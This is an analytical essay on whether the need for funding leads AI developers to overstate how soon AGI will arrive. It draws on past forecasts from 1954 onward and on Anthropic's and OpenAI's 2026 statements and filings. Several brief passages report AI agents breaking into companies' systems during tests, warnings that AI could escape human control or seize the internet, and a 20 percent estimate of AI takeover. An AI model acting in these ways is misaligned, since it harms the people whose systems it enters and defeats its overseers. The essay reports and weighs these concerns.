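In a 2019 essay, AI researcher Jessica Taylor argued that predicting AGI soon attracts funding, and that this had distorted beliefs about when it would arrive. She called the result a scam. To show how far the distortion had spread, she mentioned a survey in which most technology executives expected the "singularity", a runaway rise in machine intelligence, within ten years.

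One reader objected that honest people with unconscious biases are not running a scam. He wrote that Taylor would have been offended if he had called her a liar and then explained that he only meant she was biased like everyone else. Taylor replied that the pressures work regardless of how conscious people are of them. She gave the example of the financier Bernie Madoff, who ran a pyramid scheme whether or not he admitted to himself that he was lying.

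The reader was right about the word "scam", which suggests intent, while Taylor's argument was about pressure. But the experiments on paid persuaders support her account of the mechanism, since people who expected to gain by persuading others became more confident without deciding to deceive anyone. Intent matters much less to someone who only wants to know when AGI will arrive than to a court deciding whether to punish a developer.

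The same reader said that Taylor could have written an equally convincing essay about bias towards long timelines. She disagreed, but another commenter sketched one. In that commenter's view, most AI researchers considered long timelines more respectable and associated short ones with hype. Those who had lived through the "AI winters", when funding dried up after earlier promises failed, feared that more hype would end the same way.

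Fear of a collapse is a reason to give a late date, but it probably affects any one laboratory less than the need for money does. A laboratory keeps all the funding its early date attracts, while the whole field shares the damage from a collapse. The fear should therefore most affect professors and professional bodies, who care about the field's reputation, and least affect a company that needs money this year.

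Taylor had also cited AI researchers' attacks on Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had long criticized the field's main method. One of the researchers she quoted replied that she had taken him slightly out of context, and she added a note to her essay. Another commenter thought the researchers were annoyed because Marcus seemed to be claiming credit for ideas they already held. So the episode is weak evidence that AI researchers punished people for expecting AGI to take longer.

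### Nonprofits, academics and skeptics

Taylor's critic also pointed out that most of the people he knew who argued for short timelines worked for nonprofits, not businesses. But nonprofits can have a financial interest too, since a charity that works on the dangers of AI can raise more money if the danger looks near. Another commenter argued that universities and think tanks have even more reason than businesses to call a new technology dangerous, because they sell advice and people want more of it when a technology frightens them.

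The sums are much smaller than Anthropic's. But a person's salary can matter as much at a charity as at a company, so total budgets are a poor guide to how strong the bias is.

Some nonprofits may sound more certain that AGI will arrive soon than they are. If it does arrive soon, few people will have had time to work on making it safe, so an extra year of work does more good in that case than if AGI is decades away. A group that gives early arrival only a one-in-five chance may sensibly spend most of its effort preparing for it. Outsiders could wrongly conclude that the group expects AGI soon.

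People with short timelines sometimes refuse to explain them, for fear that the explanation would help someone build AGI. If a researcher thinks two existing techniques would work well together, saying so might lead a laboratory to try combining them. This could be a good reason for silence, but it leaves listeners with a date they can't check. As a compromise, one commenter suggested that researchers publish their probabilities for each date and say how much of their reasoning is secret.

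Skeptics can have money at stake too. Marcus and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, also a well-known skeptic, helped found a robotics company, Robust.AI, in the year of Taylor's essay. In *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog*, Marcus argues that AGI will require new ideas, not just better code. If investors believe that, anyone selling a different approach benefits. A researcher who knew Marcus wrote in 2019 that Marcus himself spoke optimistically about AGI in the fairly near future, so his objection was mainly to the method. Like the rival who wants the same budget for a different machine, he is not a neutral source on when the first one will be ready.

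People with a financial reason to make a claim can still turn out to be right. Six years after the essay, one sympathetic reader admitted to having been far too pessimistic about AI's practical and economic effects. This reader wrote that the boosters, whatever their incentives, had been "directionally correct" in 2019, although "AGI" may have been the wrong word for what they saw coming. This is one person's judgment, and it is more about how important AI would be than about when AGI would arrive.

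### A date that helps to bring itself about

AI developers already sell products and have received large sums of the money they wanted, whereas the artificial heart's advocates had nothing to sell while the device was being developed, and fusion companies still supply no electricity. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing in 2025, about three times as much as in 2024, while its revenue grew 12-fold to nearly $4.6 billion. If more money speeds up the work, stating an early date can make the technology arrive sooner by attracting money.

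Suppose a technology needs three years of work that money cannot hurry, and another $300 billion of work that money can. Then

years taken = 3 + 300 / (funding per year in billions)

Suppose also that investors pay more when the promised date is nearer.

| Promised wait | Funding per year | Actual wait | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 years | $25 billion | 15 years | 1.25 |
| 6 years | $75 billion | 7 years | 1.17 |
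| 2 years | $150 billion | 5 years | 2.5 |

Every promised date in the table is too early, yet the technology arrives ten years sooner after the two-year promise than after the twelve-year one. The six-year promise is nearly right only because investors believed it. A skeptic who predicted 15 years would also have been right if investors had provided only $25 billion a year. A forecaster must therefore compare an advocate's date with a disinterested estimate that assumes the same funding to find out how much the advocate exaggerates.

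The example depends on how much of the work money can buy. The artificial heart program had money but lacked basic science. If Marcus is right that AGI needs new ideas, the three years in the formula could be thirty, and extra data centers would make little difference. Anthropic's sales show that money has produced useful products, but not how much work remains before AGI.

Promises can also lead rivals to spend money. A commenter on Taylor's essay recalled that Soviet officials could see that the Space Shuttle would not save money, concluded that the Americans must have a secret use for it, and built a copy. An AI developer that states an early date could similarly lead a rival company or government to start its own program, even if the developer was only trying to impress investors.

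Having products also lets AI developers inflate their results as well as their dates. Managers in Stein's model inflate the results that investors use to predict later ones, and AI investors watch every new AI model for signs of future progress. Fortune (2026) reports two figures from Anthropic in June 2026: Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that the company added to its software, and engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Anthropic measured both figures itself, and a company's progress toward AGI may not increase as fast as its code output, but neither point shows that Anthropic inflated the figures.

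### Warnings before a share sale

Those figures came from *When AI builds itself*, an essay that Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro published on the company's website. They warned that humans might lose control of AI systems that could build their own successors. Days earlier, Anthropic had announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the regulator. Fortune noted that the company was urging an industry-wide pause just as it prepared to go public. Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* calls such writing "marketing gold". On this reading, investors can also take a warning that a product might escape human control as a sign that the product is extremely powerful.

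The timing is not strong evidence for this. Researchers from OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021 because they were worried about safety, so they held these views five years before the share sale. But the company has needed investors ever since, and the warnings may have helped in earlier funding rounds too.

The prospectus is a better test, because if danger sells shares, Anthropic should have stressed it most to people about to buy them. The document devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 for Musk's SpaceX, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, calls these perhaps the wildest risk disclosures ever from a company going public. But long lists of risks are common, as Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings, told CBS News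 for *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. They also give a company some protection if investors later sue.

Mowshowitz read the same prospectus and thought Anthropic had played down the danger. In his view, the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and tried to sound as much like a normal company as possible. Nolan compared the prospectus with those of other companies, while Mowshowitz compared it with what Anthropic says elsewhere. Mowshowitz's comparison is more useful here because it shows how the same company addresses different audiences. If he is right, Anthropic thought its usual warnings would put investors off.

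At least one analyst, Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research, told the Los Angeles Times that misbehaving models raise doubts about whether AI companies can keep growing. Yet the shares opened 34 percent above the offer price, so the warnings can't have frightened buyers much. It's unclear whether the warnings attracted them, because the buyers had also seen revenue grow 13-fold in a year.

### What a near date costs

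Advocates for fusion and the artificial heart were penalized only for being late, and usually lightly. An AI developer may also face consequences if people believe its timeline. People who think that powerful and dangerous AI is two years away may want to regulate it now. Anthropic told investors that rapid progress could lead to "regulatory intervention". Moran reports that advocacy groups are already suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. These consequences come soon after the promise, so the developer has more reason to take them seriously than a penalty ten years away.

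The penalty for missing a stated date still looks small. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, so other shareholders cannot outvote them if Anthropic misses a date. A trust that is meant to be financially disinterested chooses most of the directors, but its job is to protect the company's public purpose. It has no obvious reason to punish a forecast that proves too early. Anthropic also qualifies its promises. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports that the prospectus uses the term "Company Purpose", which refers to developing AI for the benefit of humanity, 42 times, and quotes the company's statement that it cannot assure investors of achieving it.

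Some developers have made decisions that clearly cost them money. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests. OpenAI had also filed confidentially for a share offering in June, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, signaled that the offering would not go ahead amid growing safety risks. A company interested only in raising money quickly would have been reluctant to hold back the model or the offering.

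Shelving the model is good evidence that OpenAI took the problem seriously, but weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. A model can fail a safety test because it is unreliable, without being close to AGI. OpenAI may also have expected releasing the model to hurt the company more than holding it back would, since other AI agents had recently broken into companies' systems during tests.

The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier" asking the whole industry to slow down. Moran quotes him as writing that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Slowing down would delay products, so this looks like a statement against interest, one that would lose the speaker money or support if people believed it.

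But Amodei was asking every company to slow down, which would hurt Anthropic much less than slowing down alone. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will pace its work only if the industry does. Like DeBakey's date, Anthropic's sacrifice is conditional. Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic was struggling against OpenAI that quarter, and a company that has fallen behind loses less from a pause. However, Altman and Musk echoed the call, so Anthropic's weakness cannot explain all the support for a slowdown.

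The request also assumes a short timeline. Anyone who believed Amodei would conclude that critical capabilities were near, which makes AI companies look valuable, and that the companies might hold those capabilities back, which makes them look less valuable. Asking for a delay is therefore against his interest, but saying that the delay is urgent is not clearly against it.

On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to have confidence in its systems, and he did not mention rivals. Anthropic had set the offer price the day before, so the promise could not reduce what it raised. Its use of resources is stronger evidence. Anthropic said that about 6 percent of its AI research computing power went to safety work in a sample week in July, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.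 That seems low for a company that expects critical capabilities soon, although safety research may need more people and less computing power than other work.

### Interviews, filings and orders for computers

If developers state short timelines because they need money, they should give funders earlier dates than they give in private. Clark's statements in 2026 allow a partial comparison. In May, he told Axios that a model would probably train its successor by the end of 2028. His June essay with Favaro includes a timeline of AI development that labels the same stage "20XX?".

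The two statements are compatible, since someone can think an event is 60 percent likely by 2028 and still decline to put a year on a chart. Both were public, and the vaguer one appeared after Anthropic submitted its draft prospectus, when its lawyers had reason to discourage forecasts. This fits Lang and Lundholm's finding that companies do not make more forward-looking statements before a share sale.

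Anthropic was also cautious in its prospectus, which might surprise someone who had heard only Clark's forecast. Mint's *Anthropic warns of ‘catastrophic threat to humanity’* quotes the company as telling investors that much of its evidence on how fast AI is accelerating research comes from lagging indicators, and that its ability to forecast progress is limited.

Investors can sue a company over what its prospectus contains. American law protects many company forecasts from such lawsuits if they carry suitable warnings, but not forecasts made in a company's first public offering. We would therefore expect a vague prospectus and a precise interview from an honest forecaster with a careful lawyer, as well as from someone who exaggerates when it is safe. The prospectus does show how much certainty Anthropic was willing to defend in court.

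Amodei made a more testable claim in September. According to Boston 25 News, he warned that an AI able to direct a swarm of agents and seize control of the internet might be only six to 12 months away. He said this while the draft prospectus was under review, so he was not avoiding near dates altogether. He will very probably still be in his job when that time is up, so he has more to lose from being wrong than an official who promises a cure in 25 years. But his warning was about what AI could do, so if no swarm appears, he can still say that one was possible and nobody chose to release it.

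Internal emails and planning papers that become public through lawsuits would help more, because they can show what the founders told one another while they were pitching to investors. The fairest comparison between an internal schedule and a pitch would use the same definition of AGI and the same assumed funding, because a schedule for a small budget should have a later date than a pitch for a large one.

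Equipment orders are the next best evidence of what a company believes, since a company that only pretends to expect rapid progress has little reason to sign contracts that depend on it. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI by 2029 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036. These orders suggest that Anthropic expects fast growth. That fits a sincere belief in AGI by 2028, but Anthropic would also need the computers if it merely expected many more customers for its current products. Even a sincere belief can be biased, as the debaters' beliefs were.

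### Firms with money and people without shares

If companies shorten their timelines to win funding, one with secure funding should give later dates than an equally informed one that has to raise money. Some older statements fit this prediction. By 2018, Geoffrey Hinton of Google, Demis Hassabis of its sister company DeepMind, and Yann LeCun of Facebook had all said publicly that human-level AI was far off. Their employers could pay for research out of advertising profits.

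These statements are at least eight years old, so comparing them with what Anthropic's founders said in 2026 would be unfair. A proper test would compare forecasts made in the same month, using the same definition of AGI. The three men may also have played down AGI to protect the field from hype, as the commenter on Taylor's essay suggested.

It is also hard to say which companies are rich enough not to need to impress anyone. Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, almost as much as it had ever raised, but Mowshowitz puts its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. The June cash and the money from the share sale would together cover about a quarter of that, so Anthropic still depends on rapid growth or more investors for the rest.

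Large technology companies also have reasons to want people to believe in short timelines. Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic, and each has a contract to sell it more than $100 billion of computing. If stating an early date helps Anthropic raise money, it also helps Google and Amazon get paid. So even if their executives gave dates as early as Anthropic's, the need for funding could still affect the dates that developers state.

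Comparing leaders with their staff runs into the same problem, because the staff own shares. Some Anthropic employees have pledged theirs to charity, but a higher share price still benefits them through the causes they care about. Former employees may own shares too. The best witnesses would be former employees who understand the technology and have sold or given up their shares.

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and has said that he refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company, although he expected the refusal to cost him his shares. He then published some of the best-known short timelines in the field. A desire to raise OpenAI's share price can hardly explain them. However, he now runs a nonprofit that makes AI forecasts, and it may attract more attention and donations when AGI looks near.

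The public hears mostly from former staff with short timelines, such as Kokotajlo. Someone who thinks dangerous AI is two years away has a strong reason to resign and speak out, while a colleague who expects it in thirty years is more likely to stay, or to leave quietly for a better salary. A private survey of everyone who left a laboratory in a given year would avoid this bias.

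## How AI forecasts made to funders have turned out, 1954 to 2026

AI researchers have been giving funders dates for future advances since 1954, and many of those dates have passed. The early forecasts were off by years. Some recent ones have been closer, and AI developers have also made forecasts about their own businesses that proved much too low.

### Translation within five years

On January 7, 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters in New York a computer that translated Russian into English. An operator who knew no Russian typed in sentences, and the machine printed translations such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech". Leon Dostert, who ran Georgetown's language institute and had started the project, said that "five, perhaps three, years hence" electronic translation in important areas of several languages "may well be an accomplished fact" (Hutchins, 2004, *The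 Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*). IBM's Cuthbert Hurd expected a computer designed specially for translation in three to five years, according to a press report that Hutchins (1994) reprints.

The machine had a vocabulary of 250 words and followed six rules. One rule dealt with the Russian stem "ugl-", which can belong to the word for "angle" or the word for "coal". A code in the dictionary made the program check the next ending, and the machine printed "angle" if it was "-a" and "coal" if it was "-ya". The rules could use only neighboring words and endings, and no word could have more than two translations. The sentences included no questions or negatives, and nearly all the verbs were in the third person.

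Most of the sixty or so sentences were about chemistry, and with a larger dictionary the program could have translated more like them. But the reporters preferred the twenty or so on other subjects, and Hutchins concludes that the Georgetown team had written dictionary entries and codes just for those. The demonstration therefore gave little evidence about translating ordinary text, which makes Dostert's date an overpromise. He did warn that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English one out at the other. He may also have believed his forecast, because a year later he was still making large claims for the experiment in an academic book.

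Hutchins thinks Dostert's more important aim was to attract money for research at Georgetown, and writes that he succeeded. But the money took two and a half years to arrive. Soviet researchers read about the demonstration and had a similar system ready by early 1956. That June, Georgetown received a grant from the National Science Foundation. It seemed at the time to be a response to the Soviet work, but the money came from the CIA, whose director was a good friend of Dostert's. The demonstration probably helped, but the Soviet program and the friendship could explain the grant even without the early date Dostert had forecast.

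After the researchers got the money, they studied the 1954 program for a few months and abandoned its approach. One could fairly count Dostert's five years from 1956, which would have made the project due in 1961. But when Georgetown tried to produce useful translations in 1962, people had to correct the output, and the corrected translations took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human translations.

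In 1964 the government agencies funding this research set up a committee, ALPAC, to review it. ALPAC (1966) found that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text without human help and that none was "in immediate prospect". It cited a test in which people reading uncorrected machine translations of physics papers were 21 percent slower than readers of human translations and understood 29 percent less.

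Dostert's five-year forecast has a slip ratio of at least 2.5, measured from 1954 to the report. The ratio would fall to 1.8 if the Georgetown systems that laboratories in Tennessee and Italy were using by about 1963 counted as fulfilling the forecast. That would be generous, because those systems translated Russian into English and Dostert had spoken of several languages.

By the time of the review, some people with a stake in machine translation had become much more cautious. Paul Garvin, who had worked out the linguistic rules for the 1954 demonstration, now worked for a company with its own experimental system. He told the committee he would not advise his company to start a translation service. Victor Yngve, who led the project at MIT, said it was "anybody's guess" how soon researchers would gain the basic knowledge they lacked. This fits the prediction that people give later dates when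 being wrong could hurt them, but both men had also had ten years to learn how hard translation was.

### Who paid for the early date

Hutchins (1996) writes that the ALPAC report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for about twenty years. Nelson (1967) found only a few American institutions still working on it. The committee had estimated ten years of spending at $20 million, but Hutchins thinks American research received closer to $12 million or $13 million.

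Georgetown had received no funding since 1963, three years before the report, so the cuts fell mainly on other groups. Some of these groups had disliked the 1954 demonstration, objecting to doing research through newspapers and to presenting the sentences as real translations. They were also Georgetown's rivals. Some researchers are wary of hype because it can harm other groups in this way.

The demonstration also made later work look worse than it was. ALPAC printed samples from four newer systems and observed that the 1954 sentences were more readable. Hutchins calls this comparison a major flaw, because the newer systems had to translate an article that nobody had prepared for them, while Georgetown had built its program around the sentences it would translate.

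### Promises that had to grow

In 1957, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, famously told a meeting of operations researchers, many of whom had military ties, that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, after 40 years instead of ten, which gives a slip ratio of 4.

*Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) argues that such statements persuaded the Defense Department's new research agency, ARPA, to fund AI at unprecedented levels. Simon and Newell said they wanted "intellectual leaders" to take notice, which is not the same as asking for a grant. The government had created ARPA in response to the Soviet Sputnik, and the agency might have funded computer research without any forecast about chess. Historians also tend to quote the boldest forecasters. Coefficient Giving's *What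 Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* concludes that some early researchers, but not all, thought human-level AI might take only a couple of decades.

Hans Moravec's account of the following years is closer to direct evidence about the role of funding. He told Daniel Crevier, for a 1993 history of AI that Garvey quotes, that many researchers' first promises to the agency had been much too optimistic and that their results fell well short. He said they thought they could not promise less in their next proposal, so they promised more.

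Suppose a laboratory promises a funding agency a program that will understand 1,000 words in three years, but the program understands only 300 by then. The researchers now expect to reach 700 after another three years. Saying so would reveal that six years of funding will produce less than they had promised for three, so they promise 1,500. Each inflated promise sets a minimum for the next, so the gap between promise and evidence can grow even if nobody becomes more optimistic.

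Moravec thought the agency, unlike the investors in Stein's model, had believed what it was told and felt duped when it learned otherwise. It then decided to punish some of the researchers by cutting contracts worth $2 million a year to almost nothing. The penalty was heavy but came in the early 1970s, long after the first promises.

Moravec was recalling what other people had felt some twenty years earlier, so the proposals would be better evidence. If he was right, laboratories that missed their targets should have increased their promises in the next proposal more often than laboratories that met them.

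The penalty did not last. In the early 1980s Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, helped revive American funding by warning about a ten-year, $500 million computing project that Japan was planning. According to Garvey, Feigenbaum praised the project at a conference in Tokyo in 1981, then came home and toured computer science departments warning against it. He and a coauthor described the project as a bid for economic dominance, although the Japanese plan included no commercial products. The defense agency soon began its own billion-dollar AI program. One person at a conference on the new program called it "already a success. We've got the money."

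### Five recent claims

The table below lists five dated claims from 2024 and 2025. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, examined two of them in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* and *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. On the website Metaculus, volunteers forecast when AI will pass particular tests. Anthropic and OpenAI supplied the other results themselves.

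| Speaker | Wording | Due | Result | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, April 2024 | AI "smarter than the smartest human" is "probably next year, within two years" | April 2026 | Missed | Metaculus forecasters, indirectly |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | "three to six months", to a world where "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | Missed, with about half at Anthropic | Redwood Research |
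| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | In twelve months AI "may" be "writing essentially all of the code" | March 2026 | Over 80 percent at Anthropic in May 2026 | Anthropic |
| Jack Clark, March 2025 | "perhaps powerful systems will arrive towards the end of 2026 or in 2027" | End of 2027 | Not yet due | Redwood Research expects a miss |
| Sam Altman, October 2025 | "an automated AI research intern by September of 2026" | September 2026 | Declared achieved | OpenAI |

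These five claims cannot show how accurate developers usually are. They attracted attention because they were bold, and they leave out executives who never named a date, whose forecasts cannot be checked. Not all of the claims were addressed to funders. Amodei made his two at the Council on Foreign Relations, where he also asked the government for help with electricity, security and export controls.

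### Who writes the code

Amodei did not say whose code he meant. Fortune (2025) took him to mean everyone's, and on that reading he was badly wrong. About six months later, The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade the forecast. Claude gave it an F and estimated that AI was generating 20 to 25 percent of the code that reached finished products. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but a real figure near 90 percent would have been hard to miss.

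Redwood Research read the forecast more generously, as a claim about Anthropic alone. It estimated that after seven months AI was writing around 50 percent of the company's merged code, the code engineers add to its shared software. On a minority of teams the share was about 90 percent. Counting scripts that are run once and thrown away would also bring the company's overall share closer to 90 percent. Redwood relied partly on private conversations with Anthropic's staff, so outsiders cannot check its estimate.

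By then Amodei was saying the forecast had come true. In an interview with Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, he called it "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90 percent of all the company's code, Amodei said it was true on many teams but "not uniformly". News reports repeated the first answer. Redwood was more troubled by Amodei's claim than by the forecast, because he was describing the present and could have asked his staff for the number.

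*When AI builds itself* gives Anthropic's official figure as more than 80 percent of merged code in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. If the share was still below 90 percent in May, the slip ratio is at least 2.3, using the later end of Amodei's range.

Informal claims from Anthropic were higher than this official figure. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Boris Cherny, who runs the company's coding product, had said AI was generating "pretty much 100%" of the code across the company. Four months later, Anthropic's own count was "over 80 percent". Cherny may have been counting differently, or speaking loosely about the engineers around him. Also in January, Amodei forecast that AI might be doing most or all of a software engineer's work within six to twelve months. This was roughly the same time he had given for AI to write the code, which is an easier goal.

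Still, the share of AI-written code rose from a few percent to more than 80 percent in little over a year. A skeptic who expected 50 percent by May 2026 would have been further off than Amodei. Redwood expected him to miss his date, and calculates that a full forecast of its own would have beaten his by a little over one bit, meaning it would have given the actual outcome slightly more than twice the probability that his did. That margin is too small to suggest that Amodei's forecast was worthless.

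The share of code written by AI also makes the gain in productivity sound larger than it is. If AI did 90 percent of a fixed amount of work without taking any of engineers' time, they would finish in a tenth of the time. But engineers do more than write code, and when code is easier to produce, people write things they would otherwise have skipped. Redwood guessed that AI writing 90 percent of the code would make engineers less than twice as productive.

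METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, calculated that Anthropic's growth in code output could imply a gain of about 2.3 to 2.7 times, assuming AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. It added that the gain could be smaller if AI writes longer code for the same purpose, or if much of the new code is barely useful. Anthropic's technical report on its Mythos model put the overall gain in research and development "well short of" twofold. The company's claims in formal documents, both this report and its share prospectus, were therefore more modest than its headline figures might suggest.

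### Powerful AI, AGI and the research intern

In 2025, Anthropic forecast that powerful AI would arrive by early 2027. Amodei described such AI to the Council on Foreign Relations as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He expected AI eventually to be better than almost all humans at almost all things. In the same conversation, he admitted that he might be wrong.

Redwood Research expects it to be clear by mid-2027 that the early-2027 prediction was wrong. It still takes AI seriously, and sees about a 20 percent chance that AI systems will seize control of the world within ten years. It points out that Anthropic never made clear how confident it was. Some of Anthropic's statements used words like "we expect", which suggests a probability above one half, while others were weaker.

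The same problem appears within a single newsletter, *Import AI 405*, where Clark wrote that powerful systems would "likely" arrive during the current presidential term, which ends in January 2029, and "perhaps" by the end of 2026 or in 2027. If they arrive in 2028, he can say that his more confident forecast came true, but a reader who remembers only the earlier one will think he was wrong.

In 2023 Amodei said on a podcast that AI might be two or three years from seeming like "a generally well educated human" in an hour's conversation, and by 2026 this had arguably come true. In early 2025 he put a country of geniuses about two years away, a much harder goal because it requires original research. Critics have accused him of keeping AGI a constant distance away, but the two forecasts look like one moving date only if both goals are called AGI.

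Musk told the New York Times in July 2020 that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. By April 2024 his date had moved, and Reuters reported him saying that AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human "next year, within two years". Both dates have passed. Nobody officially judges whether such forecasts have come true, but in July 2026 Metaculus forecasters still did not expect even "weakly general" AI until August 2028. That standard is much lower than Musk's, covering tasks such as holding a conversation, passing a school exam and learning a video game.

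Musk's dates seem to have been too early more because of how he thinks about technology than because xAI, his AI company, needed money. He gave the 2024 date to the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund weeks before xAI announced that it had raised $6 billion, which fits the funding explanation. But he had been just as wrong in 2020, three years before he founded xAI, when he was mostly warning people about AI.

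OpenAI is the only developer in the table to have declared a dated goal met on time. In October 2025, Altman announced the goal of building a research intern and said the company might "totally fail" to reach it. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI reported that by its own measurements it had succeeded. Altman's announcement had included no test, and OpenAI defined the intern as a system that can do, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

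According to Help Net Security, people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed. That may be acceptable for an intern, who needs supervision. But meeting a deadline is weaker evidence of good forecasting when the developer sets the goal, defines it and measures the result. NASA was in a similar position when it called the Shuttle operational after four flights. OpenAI's next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, will be easier to judge if the company publishes a test beforehand.

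### Forecasts that were too low

Anthropic's business forecasts were too low, which suggests that developers were not optimistic about everything to do with AI. Clubic, a French technology site, reported in May 2026 that Amodei had planned enough computing capacity for tenfold growth a year. In the first quarter, revenue and usage grew at an annual rate of about eightyfold.

The gap is smaller than those figures suggest, because annual rates magnify a single quarter. Growth of tenfold a year means multiplying by the fourth root of 10 each quarter, and likewise for eightyfold:

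10^(1/4) ≈ 1.8 and 80^(1/4) ≈ 3.0

Anthropic planned for revenue to grow by about 80 percent in the quarter, but it tripled. The plan was closer to the 13-fold growth over the first nine months of 2026, although a shortage of computers may have limited that growth.

An older projection, from early 2025, missed by more. Anthropic projected revenue of as much as $34.5 billion for 2027, and its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 almost matched that, more than a year early. When the projection was made, some critics cited AI developers' revenue projections as evidence against their AGI dates, because the sums looked too small for companies about to build machines that could do most people's jobs. Anthropic grew much faster than it projected, but this does not settle the argument about AGI, because a product can sell very well without being AGI.

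These errors contradict the funding account less than they first seem to. A company could go bankrupt if it buys computers for eightyfold growth and gets tenfold, so it has good reason to plan cautiously. Investors also see revenue within months, and they may punish a company that falls short of its own projection. In the study by Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki, managers who were about to sell shares seemed to prefer forecasts they could beat. Developers may be cautious about sales and bold about AGI because a mistake about sales harms them more.

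Amodei's code forecast fits this explanation badly. It was due within six months, and it still had not come true by then. Perhaps he expected little trouble if he missed, since only Anthropic could count its own code. Or he may have been an honest forecaster who overestimated AI's ability and underestimated demand for it. Those are separate quantities, and even an unbiased person would sometimes err in opposite directions on them.

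Anthropic is also an unusual case, since it grew faster than almost anyone expected. AI companies that overestimated their sales are more likely to have closed or been sold, and fewer people remember their projections.

### How independent forecasters have done

People with less to gain from predicting an early date have often been too pessimistic about AI. Researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to need about two more years to write simple Python programs, which it could arguably do already. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, concluded from recent test results that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

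That matters for measuring an overpromise, because one factor in the slip ratio is the error in the disinterested estimate. Suppose a developer promises a result in two years, the median expert says eight, and the work takes four:

4 / 2 = (8 / 2) × (4 / 8) = 4 × 0.5

When the developer promised a date, the expert predicted the work would take four times as long. It took twice as long as promised, so judging the promise by the expert's estimate makes the developer seem to have exaggerated much more than the result shows.

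Comparing AGI dates also requires similar definitions, because small changes in wording can move a forecast by decades. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would outperform people at every task. The combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047. When the question was when machines could fully do every occupation, the forecast gave an even chance by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second milestone should not come 69 years after the first.

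The table sets developers' dates beside current or recent independent ones.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | A "country of geniuses in a datacenter" | Early 2027 |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 (a target) |
| Clark, May 2026 | An AI model fully trains its own successor | 60 percent or more by the end of 2028 |
| Redwood Research, late 2025 | Full automation of research engineering at the leading AI company | About the start of 2032 |
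| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | The first general AI system, including robotic skills | October 2032 |
| FRI's superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI better than a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| FRI's experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

Superforecasters are people with an excellent record of predicting events, mostly over short periods. The FRI figures assume that AGI arrives before 2100, so they make it look closer than the experts expected. The median panelist saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100 and, if so, an even chance that this would happen by 2050. The experts were therefore giving AGI only about a 40 percent chance by 2050.

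FRI's definition is the closest match for Anthropic's, because both concern only mental work. The two dates are 23 years apart, partly because of the word "every" in FRI's definition. If AI overtakes professionals in 95 percent of occupations by 2032 and in the last few by 2050, AGI by FRI's definition would arrive in 2050, but Amodei could reasonably claim that his country of geniuses had arrived in 2032, about five years later than Anthropic predicted.

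Metaculus's later date is closer to Anthropic's, but it is for a system less like the one Anthropic promised. Metaculus will count a system as the first general AI only if it can assemble a complicated model car from instructions. A delay in robotics could therefore postpone the date by years without affecting anything Anthropic promised.

The best comparison is between Clark's forecast and Redwood's, because both concern AI doing AI research. Redwood's median was about three years later, although research engineering is only part of training a successor. Redwood had some private information from Anthropic's staff and no AI products to sell, so it is fairly close to an equally informed outsider. But its forecast was about half a year older than Clark's, so some of the gap may reflect what Clark had seen in those months. Redwood had also called full automation before 2029 plausible.

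## How a forecaster should discount an interested party's date

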